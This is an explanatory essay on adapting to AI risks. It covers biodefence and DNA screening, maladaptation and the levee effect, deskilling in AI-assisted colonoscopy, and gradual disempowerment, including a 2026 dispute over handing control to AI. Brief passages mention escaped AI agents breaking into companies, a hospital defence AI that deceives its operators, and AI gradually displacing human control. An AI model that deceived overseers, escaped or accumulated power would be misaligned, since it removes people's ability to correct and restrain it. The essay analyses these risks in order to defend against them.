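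Results in ordinary life are less impressive. A trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant fall in respiratory infections on its main measure. This may be because residents also caught infections in rooms without lamps. Cleaning the air in a few rooms is a poor test of cleaning it in most shared buildings, which nobody has tried on a large scale. Since 2023 an American engineering standard has specified how much clean air buildings should supply during an outbreak, but following it is generally voluntary.

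Bengio and colleagues conclude that reducing indoor transmission and developing broad-spectrum antivirals, which work against many viruses, could probably lower biological risk whether or not AI was involved. These measures would also help against ordinary flu.

### Vaccines and treatments

The first Covid-19 vaccine authorised after a full trial took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. That speed was possible because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt to a new virus by changing the genetic instructions they carry.

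CEPI, an international vaccine funder, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a threat, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting this target for Covid-19 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. The target has not yet been met, and in August 2025 the US government took a step away from it by winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

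Even in 100 days, infections that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold, unless the disease ran out of people to infect first. If masks, clean air and isolation lengthened the doubling time to four weeks, infections would grow about 12-fold. The vaccine would therefore save far more people if these defences had slowed the spread before it arrived.

Treatments can come sooner if an existing drug works. Britain's RECOVERY trial began in March 2020 and showed by June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial could start quickly because the health service already had a network of hospitals and research staff for running trials.

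AI may speed up the search for vaccines and drugs. OpenAI gives vetted developers and government partners access to its biology model for this kind of work, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. But doses still have to be manufactured and delivered. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate Covid-19 vaccine coverage, even though the global rollout was the fastest in history.

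### Defences that take years, models that improve in months

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a biological attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can guard these steps now without strong controls on AI development, for example by screening DNA orders and tracking access to dangerous materials. They can also ask trusted experts to look for gaps.

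The best evidence for this view is a trial that Sentinel Bio co-funded, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks doing laboratory work. Access to AI models from mid-2025 didn't substantially help participants complete the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but those with AI did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. Writers at IFP think the next such trial will probably find a substantial effect.

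The need for practical skill may also be a weaker barrier than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. The test covered only advice, and a novice would still need the manual skill to follow it, but the result suggests that models can supply some of the knowledge that people once had to gain in a laboratory.

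The main objection is that these defences may not be ready in time. IFP expects vaccines, treatments and protective equipment to take years to develop and deploy, even with AI's help, so it wants both to screen DNA and to delay attackers' access to the most dangerous capabilities. The new American screening policy takes full effect about two and a half years after Toner judged that the adaptation buffer for known pathogens had begun, but open-weight models have generally trailed the frontier by months.

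Progress in biology and AI can also weaken a defence before it is finished. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that technical advances over the previous six months forced Sentinel Bio to change its screening strategy. They remain optimistic but accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and they are starting work on other parts of the supply chain.

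Restricting AI would also leave gaps. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Many capable tools are already public, and controls on the next general-purpose model would not remove them. Physical defences are needed either way, and the disagreement is over whether governments should also hold back models while they build those defences.

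Like sea walls, these defences must be in place before the disaster. The Dutch could use records of past storms to calculate how high to build their dikes, but there are no comparable records for estimating the chance of a biological attack. That chance also depends partly on the defences themselves, because an attacker, unlike a storm, can look for the least protected place or wait for a better opportunity.

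Biological defences might also deter some attackers by making them likely to be caught or to cause only a small outbreak, whereas a sea wall can't make storms less frequent. They would do much less to deter someone who didn't care about either outcome. Clean air and masks are particularly useful because they don't depend on guessing which disease an attacker would choose.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new American policy, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who calls screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Governments could test whether all these defences are ready. Independent auditors could publish the share of DNA providers that screen properly, without naming those that fail. Unannounced exercises could measure how many days pass between the first unusual sample and an alarm, and how long it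 then takes to get respirators to hospital staff. Vaccine makers could practise on harmless stand-ins for a new virus and record how long they take to produce the first usable doses and to reach large-scale production.

Researchers could repeat the novice trial, under strict security, with each new generation of models. If novices still failed while screening rose above 80% and response times fell towards CEPI's target, Kapoor and Narayanan's case would be strong. If novices began to succeed before most of those defences were finished, governments would have good reason to delay the release of such models until the defences were ready.

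## When adjusting to AI deepens dependence on it

Many ways of adjusting to AI involve using more of it, though some, such as wearing a respirator to protect against an engineered disease, do not. A hospital might buy an AI system to keep out hackers who use AI, or a power company might hand its controls to AI software that reacts faster than its staff. If people then lose the skills and equipment they used before, a failure of the new system could leave them worse off than if they had never adopted it. That would be the AI counterpart of maladaptation in climate policy.

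### How adaptation can raise the risk

In 2001 the IPCC defined maladaptation as "an adaptation that does not succeed in reducing vulnerability but increases it instead". Its Sixth Assessment Report defines it more broadly, as actions that may raise the risk of bad climate-related outcomes, now or later, including through higher emissions, greater or shifted vulnerability, more unequal outcomes or lower welfare. The IPCC adds that maladaptation is usually unintended.

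"Shifted" matters because a measure can help the people who chose it and harm somebody else. *Maladaptation*, a 2010 paper by the geographers Jon Barnett and Saffron O'Neill, puts this harm to others at the centre of its own definition. It describes five types of maladaptation, using Melbourne's response to a long drought as an example. In 2007 the state government announced a desalination plant and a pipeline to bring in water from farther north, at a combined cost of at least A$4.25 billion. The last column of the table extends the five types to AI.

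| Type of maladaptation | Melbourne's water projects | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Raises emissions | Running the plant would cause over 900,000 tonnes of emissions a year, unless new renewable power offset them | Demand for defensive AI pays for more capable models, which attackers later get too |
| Burdens the most vulnerable | Higher water bills hit poor households hardest | Attackers turn to the schools and clinics that can't afford AI defences |
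| Costs more than the alternatives | Recycled wastewater could supply 42% more water at 60% of the cost | Money for AI monitoring could have paid for backups and faster updates |
| Reduces the incentive to adapt | Households that had learned to save water have less reason to bother | Staff stop practising the tasks that AI does for them |
| Limits future choices | The city commits itself to expensive works that it can't easily abandon | A utility removes its manual controls |

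Barnett and O'Neill thought the Melbourne projects showed all five types, but the desalination plant looks better in hindsight. Although the drought broke before it opened in 2012 and Melbourne took no water from it until 2017, the city has used it in several years since. Barnett and O'Neill also criticised Santa Barbara in California for maintaining a desalination plant that had stood idle since the early 1990s. The city put that plant back into service in 2017, during another drought.

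Schipper's *Maladaptation* acknowledges that it is hard to tell in advance which measures will backfire. Insurance, for example, often looks like waste until somebody needs it. Reckien et al. (2023) judge adaptation options against a set of criteria and find that the risk of maladaptation varies considerably from one option to another.

### What people build behind a levee

Economists and geographers have measured one kind of maladaptation, the "levee effect", particularly well. A levee, an embankment along a river, keeps out ordinary floods, so more people build on the land behind it. When a flood eventually breaks through, it destroys more than it would have before the levee was built.

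Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, estimate that new levees raised the rate of house-building by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of land-use data. They found that after a levee was built, urban growth sped up more on the land behind it than in the surrounding county.

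A levee can be worth building despite the levee effect. Suppose a flood plain holds $100 million of property and a flood destroys all of it once every 20 years, an average loss of $5 million a year. A levee cuts the frequency to once every 200 years, and people respond by building until the plain holds $400 million of property. The average loss falls to $2 million a year, but a single flood now destroys $400 million of property. The levee is a good investment if the town could recover from a loss that large, but possibly a disastrous one otherwise.

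Adaptation can also reduce average losses while leaving some people worse off. Researchers at UC Davis found that the Sny Island levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year. But the levees increased the risk of damage for up to a third of the homes behind them, because a levee failure is so destructive. In the researchers' models, the levees also raised the water by up to eight feet at the nearby town of Hannibal, Missouri.

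Governments can make the effect worse when they can't commit to withholding protection. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott pointed out that people will build on a flood plain if they expect the government to protect them once they live there. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) simulates this using data on the levees that followed the US Flood Control Act of 1936. In the model, a planner who can make binding promises builds some levees and lets them gradually wear out, while one who can't builds a much larger system and draws three to four times as many people onto the flood plain.

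Rules on building can counteract this. Ding, Lin and colleagues believe that American regulation may have gradually reversed the levee effect.

### When people stop running the grid

AI can also have a levee effect. If it makes a power grid more reliable from day to day, the operator has good reason to give it more of the work and keep fewer people who could do that work by hand.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in during a failure or to reverse course. They compare this with how utilities began connecting their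 systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps run, since data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a grid operator relies on AI in a distant data centre to plan how to restore power after a blackout. The data centre may have its own generators, but if the blackout cuts the connection to it, the operator can't use the AI when it needs the plan.

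McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* describes an aim of "zero-touch recovery" for computer systems, in which software fixes the common failures and people deal only with novel ones. But as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), automation takes away the easy tasks, so operators face the hard ones with less practice.

AI may not cope with the novel failures either. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI in infrastructure struggles with cascading failures, in which one breakdown sets off others, because these fall outside the assumptions built into its training. The software and the people could therefore both perform worst in the same crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen propose limiting how much an AI system may do alone, based on how complex and risky the task is and how serious a mistake would be.

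Two events from before the current wave of AI show how much a fallback can matter. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had not trained to fly by hand at that altitude with unreliable speed readings. They let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and operating equipment by hand. They could do this because the substations still had manual switches and staff knew how to use them.

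### Doctors who had grown used to AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss from using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They mainly compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

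| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, doctors working without it found adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred than before. Even with AI they did slightly worse than before it was introduced, though chance could explain that smaller difference. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less focused without it. They also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits, if the doctors working without it had already lost some of their skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that the suggestion about earlier trials is hard to support without checking how each trial was run.

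The fall might also have little to do with AI. The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study had no data on how long each examination took. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

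A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured skill by the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

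| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. The trial had weaknesses too. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning over about two years could have hidden a loss of skill.

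Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, doctors at a hospital that plans to give up AI could regain their skills. A sudden outage would still be a problem, because the first patients would be treated by doctors who had been relying on AI the day before.

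Other studies are also reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2026) followed 53 doctors in Japan for three years. Those who already found many adenomas kept improving at unassisted colonoscopy, and the others showed no significant change. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), a study of only six doctors, those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it.

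Deskilling is therefore widely feared but not yet well established. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes findings like the Polish one as early signals that researchers still need to test properly.

In one trial from the review, even physicians trained in how AI works followed a model's wrong suggestions, which is worrying for anyone who counts on doctors to catch AI's mistakes. A person who checks an AI system's work may therefore be a weaker safeguard than one who can do the work without it.

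### Defences that only AI can operate

In computer security, going back to human methods may not be possible. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), which draws on roundtables with nearly 70 people from industry and government, warns that attackers with AI are finding flaws and breaking into industrial equipment faster than traditional defences can respond. It recommends using AI to defend that equipment too. The coalition represents security companies, which would gain from this, but the reasoning is sound, because a defence that waits for someone to approve each step will usually fail against an attack that takes seconds.

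The defender then has to let AI disconnect machines and change settings by itself. After a few years, the network may be too complicated for the staff to run without AI, much as a maintainer can end up with thousands of AI-written repairs that nobody fully understands.

Security software also needs deep access to the computers it protects, so its own failures can do a lot of damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, even though there had been no attack. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky argues that operators should stress-test the infrastructure behind AI so that one failure doesn't spread through the whole system.

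A defensive system that pursued its own aims would be worse than a faulty one. OpenAI's escaped agents had to break into other companies, but an AI system that guards a hospital's network already has access to it.

Relying on such systems also limits what governments can do later. Suppose 2,000 hospitals use a model to keep out hackers, and regulators discover that it deceives its operators. Switching it off would expose all the hospitals to attack at once, so the regulators might leave it running. Hospitals that expected this would have less reason to pay for an alternative, just as people in Kydland and Prescott's example build houses on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them.

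In the cost-minimising model of climate policy, adaptation makes mitigation less valuable because there is less damage left to prevent. Dependence on AI also makes mitigation do more harm, because restricting a system takes away protection that people rely on. The problem is smaller for a ban on training new models, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, since people could keep using existing models. It is most serious when governments need to withdraw the model that everyone depends on.

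### Electricity, vaccines and the cost of refusing

Dependence isn't always harmful. Few people in rich countries could manage for long without electricity, and hardly anyone thinks they should have refused it. When nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, hospitals ran on generators and engineers restored most of the supply by the next morning. Vaccines also create a kind of dependence, because a population that has never had measles needs to keep vaccinating its children. But people who have already been protected keep their immunity even if a factory stops making the vaccine.

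Refusing AI has drawbacks too. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. At those rates, a clinic that refused AI to preserve its radiologists' skills would find about 14 fewer cancers for every 10,000 women screened.

The colonoscopy figures give a rough idea of when reliance pays. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of eight points. Suppose that gain is real, and that doctors who are used to AI do six points worse whenever it is unavailable, as in Poland. If u is the share of the time that AI is unavailable, reliance pays as long as

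8(1 − u) > 6u

which is true unless AI is unavailable more than about 57% of the time. Ordinary outages are nowhere near that long, so even a real loss of skill would be worth accepting. But this is an average, like the $2 million a year behind the levee. It suits colonoscopy, where each missed growth affects one patient. It doesn't suit a power grid, where one outage of two weeks can do far more harm than 14 outages of a day.

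The case against refusing AI is even stronger in security, because attackers will use it whatever defenders do. A hospital that kept its traditional security methods would preserve skills that might no longer be good enough.

Fears about lost skills have also proved exaggerated before. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying that younger doctors who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. That works when better technology can fix the problems that the technology causes, but not when the technology is unavailable or nobody can trust it.

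### Telling useful reliance from maladaptation

The hospital with a generator differs from the town behind the levee mostly in what happens when the protection fails. Four questions help sort the cases.

Some adjustments to AI are easier to reverse than others. A clinic can switch off its polyp-finding software immediately, but a utility that has scrapped its manual controls and let its operators go might need years to restore manual operation. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now because they expect changing course to become prohibitively difficult as AI spreads through infrastructure.

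A fallback needs to be used regularly to confirm that it works. Hospitals run their generators regularly to make sure they will start, and a control room could run without AI for one shift a month. The days with AI off at the Polish centres in effect served as such a test. The fallback can be much worse than the normal service as long as it prevents serious harm until that service returns.

Whether AI failures happen at the same time can matter more than how often they happen. Suppose each of ten utilities has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If their systems are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is negligible, and neighbours can help a utility that fails. If all ten use the same model with one hidden flaw, there could be a 1% chance that they all fail together. Both cases average 0.1 failures a year, so an official who looked only at that average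 would miss the danger of all ten failing at once.

The last question, which is specific to AI, is whether an adjustment makes AI harder to restrain later. An organisation should be able to name a replacement for its AI system and say how long the switch would take. A government should know how many hospitals or power companies would lose their protection if it withdrew a particular model.

| Example | Reversible? | Working fallback? | Failures separate? | Can still restrain AI? |
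|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital on mains electricity, with generators | Hardly | Yes | Mostly | Not affected |
| AI that marks polyps for a doctor | Yes | Yes, perhaps a weaker one at first | Mostly | Yes |
| AI-run grid with no manual controls | Only slowly | No | Not if many grids share a model | Much harder |
| One AI defence for most hospitals | Only with a replacement | Perhaps paper records for a few days | No | Much harder |

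Dependence on electricity is hard to reverse, but it is safe because the fallback works. A poor answer to one question is therefore tolerable if the answers to the others make up for it. The last question matters most, because people who can still withdraw or replace an AI system have a chance to correct their other mistakes. If many institutions lost that ability at once, the whole society could find it hard to take decisions back from AI.

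The hospital defence does badly on nearly every question, but going without it could be worse. Hospitals should probably use it, but also have a second supplier, install updates gradually and regularly practise working with paper records. Regulators should ideally require these safeguards before most hospitals depend on the system, because a threat to switch it off will be hard to believe afterwards.

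## Gradual disempowerment and the loss of the ability to adapt

If a hospital depends too heavily on AI, a regulator can order it to keep a fallback, and voters can replace a government that neglects the problem. Both remedies assume that people outside the hospital still have power over it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly weaken that power throughout society, even if no AI system rebelled and AI capabilities improved only gradually.

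### Why institutions serve people

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI does more of the work and thinking, people lose both kinds of influence.
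4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. Losses in one system cause losses in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let it replace more.
6. If all the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may eventually struggle even to stay alive.

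The argument depends mostly on the second step. Shops sell coffee because customers have money to spend, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%. If AI did most of the work, companies would have much less reason to make what people want, unless people got money some other way.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even after it had ruined its followers.

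Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it. A company that makes its AI wait for a manager's approval may lose customers to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. People may also stop learning a skill because they expect AI to take it over, which makes them easier to replace.

### A government that lives on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues' clearest example is a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits. The invented figures below show how its relationship with its citizens might change. The government taxes wages and profits at 30%, and after automation it pays workers enough untaxed support to restore their old take-home income.

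| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Revenue lost if half the workers strike | 30% | 2.5% |
| Income support | 0 | 31.5 |
| Workers' income after tax, with support | 42 | 42 |
| Share of that income from the government | 0% | 75% |

Workers have the same amount to spend as before, and the government has more left after paying them. But a strike that would once have cost the government almost a third of its revenue would now barely reduce it, and the government can take away three-quarters of the workers' income. The strike row understates the change, because a strike before automation would also have cut profits.

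The nearest real cases are "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they don't need their citizens' taxes. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that oil and minerals had not made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one.

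Norway's example suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes. But the Norwegian state still needs human soldiers, judges and civil servants. There is no precedent for a government that can do without them as well.

### Why more time may not help

Gradual disempowerment could happen faster than its name suggests, which would leave less time to adapt. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, most likely between 2030 and 2040. That is one researcher's judgement, and the process could take much longer.

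People adapt by voting, bargaining, suing and arguing in public. A flood leaves those abilities mostly intact, so a town can still demand a higher wall. Gradual disempowerment weakens them, so people become less able to respond each year. If their influence fell by 5% a year, no single year would look like a turning point, but after 30 years they would have about a fifth of it. In climate terms, a soft limit to adaptation would become a hard one, because people can move a soft limit only while they control money or institutions.

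Prosperity could also hide the problem. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people get richer while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art reaches more people than ever but who have little say in the countries around them. "Absolute disempowerment" would be much worse, because AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

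Slow harms also compete with urgent ones for attention. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects one dangerous capability after another to cause its own emergency, and governments to make much of their AI policy during these emergencies. So although there may be years to react to gradual disempowerment, waiting is a poor strategy, and it is safest to protect people's influence while they still have plenty of it.

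### When income support helps

If wages collapsed, income support would keep people fed and give companies a reason to keep serving them, since they could still buy things. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that it shifts the burden to the state. People who had lost their economic power would then depend on a government that was becoming less dependent on them.

How well income support protects people depends partly on who can stop the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-based fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the payment, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that this was legal. Alaskans could still punish politicians for the cut at the next election, which people could not do in a country where elections had stopped mattering.

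Giving people shares in AI companies would make them less dependent on officials, but this protection might not last either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Whatever the form of support, people would be safer if they won firm legal rights to it while governments still needed their work. Governments would speed up disempowerment if they treated the payments as a substitute for giving people a say.

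### AI in government offices

More AI in government could speed up services and reduce petty corruption, but it could also make decisions harder to challenge. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, used a crude automated calculation to demand money from welfare recipients, with far less checking by staff than before. Hundreds of thousands of people received wrongful demands. Lawsuits and public pressure ended the scheme and won refunds, but this adaptation relied on courts and journalists who could understand the calculation and show it was wrong.

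An AI system gives citizens more influence when it explains a tax rule or finds the error in a benefits decision. Citizens lose some influence when AI replaces an official who might refuse an unlawful order, or when the law becomes so complicated that politicians have to ask an AI system what it means.

*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. But *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) points out that political groups are already using AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. If software does most of this work, a petition shows much less about what people want.

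### Testing the proposed safeguards

Bernardi and colleagues list several adaptations to a closely related danger, in which AI systems make high-stakes decisions that people can't effectively oversee.

The first is to limit automation in important roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. This would keep out systems that decide badly, but the trials wouldn't test what happens to the people who used to make the decisions. The limit would end once AI was good enough to replace them, which is when the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe becomes serious.

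A permanent limit on AI would avoid this, but Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Countries that gave up the gains from AI could also end up weaker than those that didn't.

Human sign-off is easy to require, but it can easily become a formality. An official who has to approve 960 decisions in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each. Sign-off protects human influence only if the official has time to understand the case, can refuse without being punished, and sometimes does refuse.

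Audits can catch harmful decisions, especially if the law protects whistleblowers. But Bernardi and colleagues note that people may need AI auditors to check work that has become too hard for them to follow. Audits also check only for bad decisions, so a government could pass every audit while its citizens lost all influence over it.

If a system turns out to be harmful, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove it from power, as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers. Trying to remove a system comes closest to directly testing who is in charge. Removal requires an agency that can overrule a rich company and a replacement ready to take over, so governments should practise it before they need it.

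The last proposal, making AI systems act as people wish even without supervision, is arguably mitigation because it changes the systems. Kulveit and colleagues think it is necessary but not enough. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, competition between owners could still push everyone else aside, so the outcome depends largely on whose wishes the systems follow. One of their own proposals is to give people AI delegates that argue for their interests and can keep up with opposing AI systems.

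Kulveit and colleagues also suggest making democratic processes faster and more representative, and requiring that people be able to understand what AI systems produce. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly could show what people want, but governments would still have to enforce its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

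### Objections

Dean Ball objects that people who expect AI to sideline humanity have overestimated how fast it will happen. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that if people with this expectation had learned five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than there is now.

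This is a fair point against confident forecasts, but it does little to refute the argument. Kulveit and colleagues give a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. If that is right, a healthy job market today is weak evidence of what comes later. Ball accepts that he could be wrong, and says it would trouble him to see autonomous AI companies beating human competitors.

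Another objection is that AI can't replace people in institutions as completely as the argument requires. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that artificial general intelligence promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. If some human officials always remain, so does some of the old safeguard, but a few hundred people at the top of a ministry are much easier to control than the hundred thousand who once worked under them.

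A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, challenges the argument by questioning whether civilisation is organised around human flourishing even now. If it isn't, the decline may have begun long before AI. But Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's systems serve people fairly well, not that they are just. People with little influence today still have something to lose if governments and employers stop needing them altogether.

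### The November 2026 dispute over ceding decisions

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing control without choosing to. In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public over whether people should ever deliberately hand over control. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. Supporters of the idea use the example of self-driving cars, arguing that if AI drives more safely than people do, requiring a human driver leads to more deaths.

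Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that people would want to stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, opposed any "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

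Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that he distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning because they were building the same kind of products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei.

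Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers support for a handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites an estimate by Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier, so the estimate is better evidence that the view exists than of how common it is.

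Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements but thinks this settles little. In his view, the only stable alternative any company has to a handover is not building superintelligence, and companies that promise human control are hoping someone will work out the details later.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task makes sense for any one system but is harder to maintain for a whole government. If AI drafts the laws, advises the ministers and assesses the appeals, people may have handed over most of the governing one task at a time. According to The Washington Times (2025), Altman similarly said in July 2025 that society could rely on AI it didn't understand and "veer off" course without anyone meaning harm. A company's promise to keep people in charge would mean more if the company named the tasks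 it would leave to people even when AI did them better. Amodei partly did this when he said that deployment may need to slow or stop where it threatens severe job disruption, or where AI builds new AI without enough human supervision.

### What to measure

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much control people have. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), but engineers could still have chosen what to build and rejected what they didn't like. It would be more useful to know how many of the changes a person understood before they took effect. Mowshowitz writes that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of AI development they have automated.

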